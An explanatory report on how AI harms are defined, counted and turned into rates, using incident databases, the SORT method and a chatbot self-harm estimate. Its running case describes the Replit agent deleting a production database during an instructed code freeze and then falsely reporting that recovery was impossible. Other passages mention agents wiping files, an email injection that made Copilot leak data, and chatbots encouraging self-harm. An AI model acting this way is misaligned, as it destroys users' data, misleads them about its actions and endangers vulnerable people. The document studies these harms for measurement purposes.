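# Measuring AI harms in practice: which occur, under what conditions, to whom and how often

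## What counts as an AI harm, and what measuring one requires

Measuring AI harms means using evidence about AI systems in use to find out what damage they do, to whom, how often and in what circumstances, and whether the measures meant to prevent that damage work. The evidence comes from press reports, legally required accident reports, AI companies' logs, surveys, health records and experiments. Most of the methods are older than AI. Epidemiologists worked out how to count cases of a disease, and aviation investigators worked out how to learn from accidents. The difficulty particular to AI is the range of things it does. A wiped database and a forged nude photograph have little in common except the technology, so anyone counting AI harms has to define them first.

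### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, which runs a community and events for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command, and acts on the results. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's production database, which held its live data. According to SaaStr, 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles disappeared during a "code freeze" in which Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing. The agent then wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covers database changes, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted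 user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's July 19 post reporting that the rollback had worked.

The evidence that harm occurred is unusually good in this case, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a public post, which Fortune (2025) quoted. Many reports are never confirmed this way. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to compare 253 records of agent incidents with the most detailed source available for each. They confirmed 168 as they stood and corrected 76, usually in a number, a date or a model name. Seven stayed unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. One of those two concerned the incident reported in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, which the broadcaster's own investigation blamed on human error.

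The amount of harm is less clear, since the data was recovered. The *SaaStr* page in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of press reports on AI failures, describes the case as a loss of production data, which a reader could easily mistake for a permanent loss. It lists SaaStr as the harmed party. SaaStr's account describes no loss to the executives whose records disappeared.

The conditions that led to the deletion are harder to establish from outside Replit. SaaStr mainly blames the use of one database for both development work and the live app, with the agent having direct access to it. The freeze existed only as an instruction, which the platform could not enforce. The agent's output attributed the deletion to panic at empty query results, but the same agent was wrong about the rollback. A language model's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence anyway, and Replit's logs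 would be better.

A single case, however well documented, cannot show how often similar cases occur. Similar stories have followed, including TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, about a coding agent that allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) draws on 547 confirmed safety failures of coding agents from the issue trackers of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public disclosures about AI agents. Neither gives the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells agent-security products, state that none of their counts estimates how common failures are or how well protections work.

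Replit responded by separating the two databases, and its current documentation states that the agent cannot modify the production one. Structural changes made with the agent, such as removing a table, still reach the production database when the user publishes, but only after a warning and the user's approval. The documentation shows that this safeguard exists, but not whether it prevents harm. To test that, Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident offline. They asked an agent to repair a broken search for executives in a project whose test routine recreates the executives table. The tests ran against the production database of 1,206 records in one version and a temporary database in the other. Current models wiped the production records in about half the sessions of the first version and in none of 15 sessions of the second.

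The zero was partly guaranteed, since the researchers had already checked that even a scripted reckless agent could do no damage in the second version. The half is more informative because it shows that an ordinary repair job often destroys the data when the database is shared. The experiment doesn't fully match the original incident, in which, by SaaStr's account, the agent ran destructive commands after the empty queries rather than a routine test. Neither figure measures how many deletions the separation has prevented among Replit's customers, which would require records from customers with and without it.

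### Two definitions

The most widely shared vocabulary comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an *AI incident* as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm of one of these kinds:

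- injury to people or harm to their health, mental health included;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An *AI hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not. The Replit deletion is an incident involving harm to property, because the OECD includes financial harm and damage to an organisation's reputation in that category.

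The second definition comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Hoffmann and Frase (2023) developed it in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* after annotating about 100 real incidents. It requires four elements: an AI system, an entity that suffers (a person, a company, a place), a harm, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The AI need not be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have happened if the system had behaved differently or been absent. CSET lets each user define "AI".

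The OECD and CSET definitions differ in two ways that affect counts. The OECD includes harm to which AI led indirectly, while CSET requires a direct link. CSET also uses "AI harm" for both a *harm event*, where damage happened, and a *harm issue*, where it reasonably could have, so a total of CSET harms may include what the OECD would call hazards. Hoffmann and Frase also separate tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost money, from intangible harm, such as distress. Their annotators disagreed more about intangible harm. In one case, an AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, which some would call a disappointment for the fans and others emotional harm.

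### Four hard cases

In an example from CSET, a self-driving car misses a red light because of the angle of the sun. If the car injures a pedestrian, both the OECD definition (Perset and Aranda) and CSET's count it as actual harm. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, the OECD calls it a hazard and CSET calls it a near miss. If nobody is at the crossing, the OECD still calls it a hazard, but CSET calls it a harm issue because there was no imminent danger. A database that mixes these categories can therefore grow quickly even if nobody is hurt.

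Harms with several causes are harder to classify. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had failed to apply its brakes after maintenance. Hoffmann and Frase exclude this case because the train's AI functions played no part. At Replit, the data loss required both the agent's command and a platform that gave the agent access to live data. SaaStr admits that it never suspected the databases were the same. The case still counts under CSET's test, which does not divide the blame, because the records would have remained without the command. When the founder of a company called PocketOS lost three months of customer data in nine seconds in April 2026, he blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus. Baba Aissa (2026), in *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type*, reports that people online blamed him instead. Both sides can be right for counting purposes. It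 is far harder to prove any causal link when the harm is, say, a mental breakdown after months of conversation with a chatbot.

Both definitions include intended misuse. Perset and Aranda define "use" to include it, and Hoffmann and Frase give the example of deepfake pornography, where the software works as its user wishes. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, separates deliberate harm from accidents because better testing reduces malfunctions but does little against a determined abuser. A scammer who has a chatbot polish an email they would have sent anyway has done harm with AI, yet the AI may have made no difference. Read strictly, CSET's requirement of a link excludes this case. An analyst who counts every fraud in which AI played some part will reach a much higher total than one who counts only the frauds that depended on it.

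Harm spread thinly over millions of people is the hardest to record as an incident. A chatbot might, for example, leave each of ten million pupils slightly worse at writing. The OECD's wording allows for this, since a "series of events" can count as a serious incident. But nobody would file a report, because no pupil could say when the harm happened or show that the chatbot caused it. Hoffmann's examples of harms that an incident database cannot easily capture include how overreliance on AI affects education and how AI companions affect human relationships. Only a comparison between large groups could detect such harms, and it would estimate the average loss without identifying any individual victim.

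### The basic terms, in one invented example

Suppose that 10,000 small firms leave all their programming to a coding agent, which works through a million sessions for them in June.

Counting AI harms requires a *case definition*, the rule that decides whether an event qualifies. For example, a definition might cover any case in which a programmer, whether a person or a program, deletes customer records from a live database without permission and the records are still missing an hour later. If 50 deletions at 40 firms met this definition in June, the count without the one-hour condition might be 200, because people undo most such mistakes within minutes. Real definitions also leave room for choices that change the count. Annotators for the AI Incident Database answer "yes", "no" or "maybe" when asked whether the technology has a clear link to the harm, so the total depends on how the analyst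 treats the maybes.

*Exposure* is the number of opportunities for harm, here the million sessions. *Harm per exposure* measures how dangerous each use is, and 50 deletions in a million sessions is 5 per 100,000. *Incidence* is the share of a population that newly suffers the harm over a period. In June, 40 of the 10,000 firms lost data, an incidence of 0.4%. Incidence can rise while harm per exposure falls. If the agent causes half as many deletions per session but the firms use it five times as much, more of them will lose data.

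*Prevalence* is the share of a group that is in a given condition at one time, or within a stated period. At noon on June 30, 12 firms (0.12%) are still without their records, including some that lost them in May. Prevalence therefore depends on how long the condition lasts as well as how often it starts, so better backups would lower it by helping firms recover sooner, even if just as many deletions occurred.

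Five of June's 50 deletions reach a public incident database, a *reporting share* of 10%. If ten appear for July, the agent may have become more dangerous, the firms may have used it more, or a reporter may have taken an interest. The database would look the same in each case. Wang and colleagues found 63 incidents that met their criteria in all of 2025 and 136 in the first ten months of 2026, and nobody knows how much of that rise comes from changes in reporting. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says the monitor's news-based collection probably covers only a subset of cases worldwide, but doesn't estimate how large a subset.

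The last requirement is a *comparison group*, because people wipe databases too. Here it is another 10,000 firms, similar in size and type of work, that employ human programmers. Ten of these firms lose records in June under the same rule, which says "person or program" so that it covers both groups. If the groups really are alike, the agent caused the loss at about 30 of the 40 affected firms that use it, and about ten would have lost records anyway. If the firms with the agent are also younger and keep poorer backups, those factors explain part of the difference.

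### Output, event and injury

Two studies that both report "harms" can measure different things, because damage from an AI system happens in stages. A *harmful output* is something the system produces that could do damage, such as a command, a piece of advice or an image. A *harmful event* occurs when damage reaches somebody, and a *lasting injury* is whatever damage remains afterwards. At Replit, the harmful outputs included the destructive command and the false statement about recovery. The harmful event was the disappearance of the live records. The lasting injury seems to have been slight, though SaaStr writes that the false statement nearly kept it from recovering the data.

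Many outputs never lead to an event, because a permission system blocks the command or a reader ignores the advice. Much of the public record concerns what a system could do. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. Kumar and colleagues classify this as a demonstrated weakness because nobody documented harm to a customer. Their catalogue has 285 records from researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, of which five involved real damage. Another 202 records came from attacks in the wild or from failures without an attacker, and 179 of those involved real damage. The overall share of records with real damage, 38%, mostly reflects how many of each kind the catalogue contains.

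Events also don't always lead to injury. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. Of the reports that make clear whether the owner could recover the files, 40% describe permanent loss (23% total and 17% partial). The true share may well be lower, because people who quickly restore their files have little reason to report the incident.

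The same stages apply to a chatbot. Replies that encourage self-harm, suicide attempts, and permanent disabilities should each be counted separately, and there will be far more of these replies than disabilities. Tests of models and studies of conversation logs mostly count outputs. Incident databases and compulsory reports mainly record events, while surveys and health records can sometimes measure the injuries.

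Whether a safeguard appears to work can depend on the stage at which harm is measured. Replit introduced separate databases, which prevent the deletion itself, together with a better rollback, which makes deletions easier to undo but no less frequent. An evaluator who counted deletions would find that the rollback made no difference, but one who counted permanently lost records might find that it accounted for most of the benefit.

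## Turning counts of harm into rates

Public counts of AI incidents are rising quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, while the OECD's news monitor reached a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the same yearly totals under the heading "The Acceleration of Documented Harm" and treats them as a sign that companies release AI faster than anyone can check it.

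The totals can't settle that, because each one is the product of three quantities:

*reported harms = exposure × harm per exposure × reporting share*

The database's total grew by a factor of 1.55 between 2024 and 2025, to 362 incidents, but harms per use could have fallen or risen. If people used AI three times as much and the same share of harms reached the database, harms per use fell by about half. If use doubled but journalists lost interest in chatbot failures and covered half as large a share of them, harms per use rose by 55%.

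If the share of incidents that get reported stayed the same, analysts could still compare one year with another. Driverless cars are a rare case where analysts can check this, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database's driverless-car entries, month by month from 2019 to early 2025. The correlation was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, raised it to at most 0.199, which could easily be chance. Part of the mismatch may arise because the database also includes Tesla cars and incidents outside California. But the press watches driverless cars closely, so news counts of less visible harms are unlikely to track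 actual incidents any better.

### What to divide by

AI incidents can become more numerous even as their rate per unit of use falls. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares an index of incidents with an index of use for 2023 to 2025. The incident index averages the AI Incident Database's entries on generative AI, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. The use index averages business spending and the numbers of users, messages and tokens (the small units of text that models process). Incidents grew almost fourfold and use about nineteenfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by 80%.

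The rate still fell when they left out any one data series, but the size of the fall ranged from 69% to 89%. Individual pairs of series differ far more: database incidents per dollar of business spending fell by 91% over the two years, while OpenAI's moderation actions per ChatGPT message fell by only 12.5% between 2024 and 2025. None of these denominators measures opportunities for harm. For example, newer models that reason at length use many more tokens per answer, which would lower a rate per token even if nobody were any safer. The numerator is worse, as Trout and colleagues admit, because it mixes harms that happened with accounts that a company banned before they did damage. Trout and colleagues claim only that use is growing faster than incidents, which their data supports.

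Even with perfect records, somebody would have to choose the denominator. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, compares three candidates for a hospital: every output of a model, every documented decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. Suppose that 20 patients suffer harm in a month, and that the hospital's records contain these numbers:

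| Denominator | Number in the month | Harms per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 1,000,000 | 2 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 50,000 | 40 |
| Patient encounters involving AI | 10,000 | 200 |

Santoro argues that each denominator implies a different theory of who is responsible, but doesn't spell the theories out. A natural reading is that a rate per output reflects on the developer, a rate per decision on the clinicians and the way the software advises them, and a rate per encounter on the hospital that installed it. A vendor could also manipulate the rate per output. If the software scored every patient twice as often, the rate would halve even though the same 20 people were harmed. The rate per encounter would not change, but it gives a trivial background calculation the same weight as a diagnosis.

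Rates per decision seem the most useful of the three. Better logging would make them possible, but most electronic health records don't yet flag AI-assisted decisions. Showing that AI caused the harm would still require a comparison with unassisted care. In hiring, nearly all of the largest American companies use software to track applicants, but nobody knows how many individual decisions AI influences.

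### The SORT method

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that exposure belongs in the question itself and should not be a correction that the analyst adds afterwards. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, turn that idea into a procedure. The analyst first writes a question with four parts, whose initials spell SORT. In their main example, on chatbots and self-harm, the parts are:

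- *Subject*: conversations between US users and conversational AI systems.
- *Opportunity*: the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
- *Risk event*: the system encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them.
- *Timeframe*: a calendar year, with 2024 compared to 2025.

With this wording, the denominator is the number of conversations about suicide, which are a tiny fraction of all conversations. The numerator is the number of harmful outputs, not injuries.

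The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in both periods, using the best evidence available. Mengesha and colleagues rank the evidence in four tiers:

1. An authoritative source, such as a register of compulsory crash reports, gives the number directly.
2. The analyst builds an estimate from several partial sources.
3. Experts give a plausible range.
4. The analyst abstains, because the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

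A rate of harm is only as reliable as the weaker of its two estimates, harm or exposure. The number of harms recorded in incident databases is a lower bound on the true number.

Finally, the analyst compares the growth of harm with the growth of exposure. If harm grew faster, harm per exposure rose. The two trends together put the question in one of four categories:

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
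|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Urgent investigation, possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Continued monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protection for those still exposed |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Continue current measures |

The labels describe directions and carry no information about scale. A "mitigating" harm can be enormous, and its total can be growing.

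### The self-harm estimate

Nobody publishes the number of conversations about suicide across all chatbots, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated it for the United States. They combined ChatGPT's weekly users, its share of chatbot web traffic and the share of its users who live in the United States to get about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They multiplied these by 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users whose conversations explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent, and summed over each year. Their estimate of exposure was about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

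The paper estimates harm by multiplying exposure by failure rates derived from OpenAI's tests of successive models: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm per exposure therefore fell from 0.60 to 0.33, or to about 1.7/3 of its 2024 value (the paper prints this fraction upside down, as 3/1.7). Because harm per exposure fell while exposure tripled, the trajectory is "mitigating", even though harmful conversations increased by two thirds.

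The harm and exposure figures are less separate than they are meant to be, because harm is calculated as exposure times an assumed failure rate. The 0.60 for 2024 is therefore the assumed rate itself, and the 0.33 is an average of three assumed rates. If the estimates of user numbers were double the true numbers in both years, correcting them would halve both totals and leave the ratios unchanged. The conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation depends almost entirely on the assumed failure rates.

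Mengesha and colleagues give each of the four totals an *uncertainty factor*, *u*, and assume a 95% chance that the true value lies between the estimate divided by *u* and the estimate times *u*. They chose a factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, which puts harm in 2025 between 2 and 8 million and exposure between 8 and 18 million. They model each total with a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of ln *u*/1.96. This distribution suits quantities that cannot be negative and whose estimates may be wrong by a multiple.

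A program then draws many random sets of the four totals and classifies each set. Changes of less than about 5% count as flat, and a set is unclassifiable if either trend is flat. With the published inputs, about 82% of the draws come out as mitigating and 14% as escalating. Both published weights are lower because the program also penalises disagreement about direction. For each trend, it takes the share of draws that point one way and subtracts the share that point the other way. It multiplies the two results to get the total weight that the four trajectories may share, and the rest is unclassifiable. Exposure almost certainly rose, so the penalty comes from harm per exposure, where 82% minus 14% leaves roughly 68%. The published result is 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating.

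The 58.6% is therefore easy to misread as the probability that harm per conversation fell, which is about 84% on the same inputs. Both figures depend on uncertainty factors that Mengesha and colleagues describe as rough estimates. If the factor for harm is 4 instead of 2, the same procedure gives about 57% unclassifiable and 31% mitigating.

### Whether the failure rates carry over

The harm estimates could well be off by more than a factor of 2. The failure rates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were highly likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". Applying these rates to every conversation about suicide probably overstates the number of harmful ones.

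Other tests show that failure rates depend heavily on the difficulty of the conversation and the definition of failure. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), 17 chatbots had 2,550 simulated conversations about suicidal thoughts, and 99.7% of their first replies included a referral to help. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), 18 chatbots talked with simulated teenagers and failed the criterion for indirect signs of suicide risk in 225 of 435 cases, or 52%. Including a referral in the first reply is a much easier standard, and a chatbot can meet it and still do harm later. But the failure rates of 0.3% and 52% differ by more than a factor of 100, the point at which experts using the SORT method are supposed to abstain, so the 2.4 million and 4 million should not be treated as counts of harmful conversations.

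The trend may still hold, since an error that is the same in both years cancels out. If real conversations went wrong a tenth as often as the tests in both years, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, and harm per exposure would still fall by the same percentage. This requires real failures to have declined at the same rate as test failures. OpenAI's estimate gives some support for this in the case of the October 2025 update, which it said reduced failures in real use by 65%, while the assumed rates imply 60%. The larger change, from the older GPT-4o to the October version of GPT-5, seems less well supported. The assumed rates imply 87% fewer failures, but clinicians who rated responses to difficult conversations found 52% fewer. Using the clinicians' figure, harm per exposure in 2025 would be above 0.4, a fall of at most about 30%. Chatbots would still have become safer per conversation,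 but the procedure would put roughly half the weight, or more, on "unclassifiable".

The other large assumption is that every chatbot fails at the same rate as ChatGPT. This matters more as ChatGPT's share of users falls, from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. Live Science's *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers asked three models the same questions 100 times each. ChatGPT answered the high-risk questions 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. Answering a factual question about suicide is not the same as encouraging it, but the wide gap between ChatGPT and Gemini, the two most popular chatbots, makes it hard to defend using one failure rate for all of them.

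Companion chatbots, which play a friend or partner, probably differ more. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* found that all 10 general assistants it examined had content policies on self-harm, but only 7 of 15 companion services did. In a small pilot, *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, two companion bots endorsed simulated teenagers' harmful proposals 58% of the time, and eight therapy bots did so 25% of the time. Some of the improvement extends beyond ChatGPT. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that newer chatbots respond much better than earlier versions when a simulated young person states suicidal intent outright, though they still often miss risk in other tests.

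### How an average can hide a worsening group

Differences between groups matter even when every number is exact. In this invented example, a chatbot's adult users multiply while its teenage users stay few:

| | Conversations | Harm rate | Harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year one, adults | 900,000 | 1% | 9,000 |
| Year one, teenagers | 100,000 | 3% | 3,000 |
| **Year one, all** | **1,000,000** | **1.2%** | **12,000** |
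| Year two, adults | 2,900,000 | 0.8% | 23,200 |
| Year two, teenagers | 100,000 | 6% | 6,000 |
| **Year two, all** | **3,000,000** | **0.97%** | **29,200** |

Overall, exposure tripled and harm per exposure fell by about a fifth, so the trajectory is "mitigating". Yet the rate among teenagers doubled, and the overall rate fell mainly because their share of conversations dropped from 10% to about 3%. If that share had stayed at 10%, the overall rate in the second year would have been 1.32%, higher than in the first. Epidemiologists routinely hold the mix of a population constant in this way when they compare death rates.

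Mengesha and colleagues recognise the problem. They note that most of the widely reported suicides linked to chatbots involve teenagers, and suggest separate analyses of teenagers and of companion platforms. But even with separate analyses, their program could miss this example. Teenage exposure is flat, so the table of trajectories classifies a doubled harm rate as "escalating". But in the version that accounts for uncertainty, the draws for exposure point up and down equally often, so the directional confidence for exposure is zero and the whole result becomes unclassifiable. An analyst should therefore check the trend in harm per exposure directly before accepting that label.

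The same arithmetic applies whenever a mix changes over time, such as when the balance shifts between types of chatbot or between easy and difficult conversations, or when a driverless fleet moves from quiet suburbs to city centres. Splitting the data by group solves this problem but requires exposure figures for each group. Santoro wants hospitals to record these figures by race, gender, insurance status and type of care.

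### Harms that the method could not classify

Rates of deliberate harm are harder to calculate because attackers don't publish their attempts. Mengesha and colleagues asked how many financial organisations with at least 1,000 employees suffered data breaches from AI-enabled cyberattacks. Verizon's annual breach reports list 117 breaches at such organisations in the year to October 2024 and 50 the following year. Over the same period, breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the sector's records don't give the organisation's size, and the companies that contribute data to Verizon change each year, so the apparent drop may be noise. No source separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

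Exposure was even less certain. Exposure here means the number of attempted attacks, including those that failed or that nobody noticed, and firms tend to deal with failed attacks internally. One can estimate that there are 1,500 to 2,500 large financial firms, but that number would barely change if each firm faced ten times as many attacks. The researchers therefore did not estimate exposure.

The result was the same for deepfake investment scams, although the evidence of harm was better. Investment-fraud complaints to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, of which some 4,400 mentioned AI. Measuring exposure would require counting the scam attempts that reach people, but the available figures count other things, such as deepfakes detected worldwide or fraud attempts at call centres. Harm and exposure are both probably rising, and the researchers guess that exposure is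 rising faster, but they did not classify the trend on that basis. By contrast, they had crash reports and estimated mileage for their driverless-car question, and put a weight of 91% on "mitigating".

Wrongful arrests after a mistaken face-recognition match can't be turned into a rate, mainly because the number of arrests is unknown. Press coverage and lawsuits reveal only a few cases a year, and the true number could plausibly be almost anything above that. Nobody publishes how many searches state and local police run, either.

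### When a news story passes for thousands of harms

In the self-harm case, incident databases were meant to provide the lower bound. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to select the entries in the AI Incident Database that matched their question and estimate how many harms each described. It found two matching entries with two harms in 2024, and 12 entries with between 10,014 and 110,025 harms in 2025.

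The 2024 entries were two individual suicides. Only six of the 2025 entries were about individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three described safety tests in which researchers deliberately provoked bad responses. The other three were composite stories about a general pattern: a psychologists' association's warning about a companion platform, OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and a survey of chatbot characters apparently designed to promote harm. The OpenAI statement and the survey account for nearly the whole increase. OpenAI's figure describes people who brought suicidal thoughts to a chatbot. For this question, that is exposure, but the model counted these people as harmed.

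The OECD's monitor produced a milder version of the same error. Matching entries rose from 8 to 77, but after the researchers removed composite stories and duplicates, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. They had checked the language model against human raters and found similar agreement on which entries matched, but the agreement scores they report don't cover how many harms the model attached to each entry, which is where this error arose.

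The inflated floor hardly affected the final classification, because even 110,025 is far below an estimate of 4 million. Such inflation would matter much more for a harm with no other source, where an analyst might use the database count as the estimate. Mengesha and colleagues also cite the database counts as agreeing in direction with their estimate, but that is weak support because most of the increase came from two news stories.

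## Incident databases built from news reports

Most public statistics on AI incidents come from two collections of news reports. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project that began in 2020, takes submissions from the public and from specialists, and its editors write entries from them. The OECD's AI incident monitor automatically searches news from around the world. A third project, MIT's AI Incident Tracker, rates the severity of the AI Incident Database's entries but collects no incidents of its own.

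### Two entries for the Replit deletion

Press coverage of the Replit deletion began with Jason Lemkin's social media posts, which Fortune and other outlets retold. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* combines five articles from Tom's Hardware, The Register, The Economic Times, Cybernews and The Cyber Express. The database numbers articles separately from incidents, so the Tom's Hardware piece is *Report 5577*. The five articles mostly repeat Lemkin's account and add Replit's apology, so they are not five independent confirmations.

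The entry names its editor, Daniel Atherton, and is worded cautiously. The agent "reportedly" deleted the data, and the companies and people involved appear under the heading "Alleged". This follows from the database's working definition. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. An entry therefore records a published allegation, which the editors have not necessarily proved. A classifier then labelled the AI as the main cause and the harm as unintentional.

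The OECD describes the monitor's process as almost entirely automatic. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". About 1,000 events a day concern AI. A small language model discards those that seem unrelated to any harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models also classify each article, and the event takes the most common label, so an "incident" becomes a "hazard" if two of its three articles are labelled as hazards. Another model uses three articles from different outlets to write the title and summary and assign the harm types. Finally, the software finds the ten most similar existing entries, and a model determines whether to merge the new event with any of them.

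This process produced a factual error about the Replit incident. The explanation in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got the data back. The AI Incident Database's entry is more accurate because it records that the agent wrongly described a rollback as impossible. The OECD's monitor also handles corrections poorly. A model writes the summary when the event enters the monitor, and the software adds new articles for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles will probably become a separate event.

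MIT's tracker is based on the AI Incident Database's articles. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model rates every incident on 13 kinds of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and psychological harm, using five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind, so a count of rated incidents is not a count of harms. MIT reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. That agreement may be weak for intangible harms, on which CSET's annotators often differed. The model's ratings are also based only on the articles, so they will probably exaggerate the damage if the articles do.

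### What the totals count

The two collections differ in size by a factor of about ten, mainly because they count different things:

| Collection | Latest total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,597 (July 27, 2026) | Incidents, including near misses |
| OECD monitor | About 17,629 (mid-September 2026) | Incidents and hazards |

*The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) gives the smaller total, based on an analysis of a full copy of the AI Incident Database. By late September, the newest incident on the database's home page was number 1697 and the newest article was number 7977. These are serial numbers, and some may be unused, but they suggest four to five articles per incident.

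The larger total comes from the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Eight of the first 17 entries on its list in mid-September were hazards, including a Chinese minister's warning about foreign spies and a UN official's call for regulation. Two entries from September 12 report that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI want to slow AI development, and they look like one story that the software failed to merge. The nine incidents are hardly comparable with one another. They include a sea battle between two drones, Iowa's plans for spending a settlement with Meta, and 12 deepfake pornography sites with about 1,200 victims.

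The AI Incident Database has a similar problem defining what counts as one incident, and composite stories like those about chatbots and self-harm are only part of the cause. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families. It is unclear when the harm began or ended, and an editor could reasonably record either one incident or one per family.

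Repeated harms may not raise the total number of incidents. If a new case has the same causes, harms and AI system as an earlier one, the editors can file it as a "variant" of the first. If Replit's agent deleted ten more databases in the same way, the total might not change. A similar deletion by Google's Gemini tool has its own incident number because the system is different. The total therefore reflects how varied AI harms are better than how often they occur.

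Trends also depend on which date the analyst uses. In September 2026 the editors added a 2022 article about a Kansas police lieutenant who used licence-plate readers to track his wife, and an October 2024 knife attack in Zürich that the attacker had reportedly planned with ChatGPT. A chart of entries by date added would show both in 2026.

### Causes and victims in the published cases

The entries are more useful for learning how harm happens. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. They took the cases from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, another collection with human reviewers, and left out the OECD's monitor because software compiles it. Two researchers practised together on a tenth of the cases, coded the rest separately and discussed every disagreement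 until they reached consensus. They recorded every failure that contributed to an incident:

| Origin of the failure | Incidents | Share of 499 | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | 60% | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | 24% | Hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact (56) |
| Design | 112 | 22% | Problematic collection or use of data (86) |
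| Release | 9 | 2% | A use the developer failed to anticipate (6) |

The shares add up to more than 100% because incidents often involve more than one failure. When someone submits a court filing with cases that a chatbot invented, Li and colleagues count both the hallucination and the person's failure to check it. Malicious use contributed to 40% of the incidents, largely through deepfakes, and 16% involved undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as cheating by students.

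Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the system. The most common category was harm to autonomy, which includes many impersonations, and in all but one case the victim was someone other than the user. The victim might be a company that paid a fraudster who used an executive's cloned voice, or a woman whose face appeared in fake pornography. When the system's users or makers were harmed, the most common cause was hallucination.

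Li and colleagues contrast this with an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, in which most of the harm fell on the person using the system. They attribute the difference to generative AI, which seems plausible because a fake video can harm people who never used the video generator. But the earlier analysis used language models to classify the cases, so some of the difference may come from the method.

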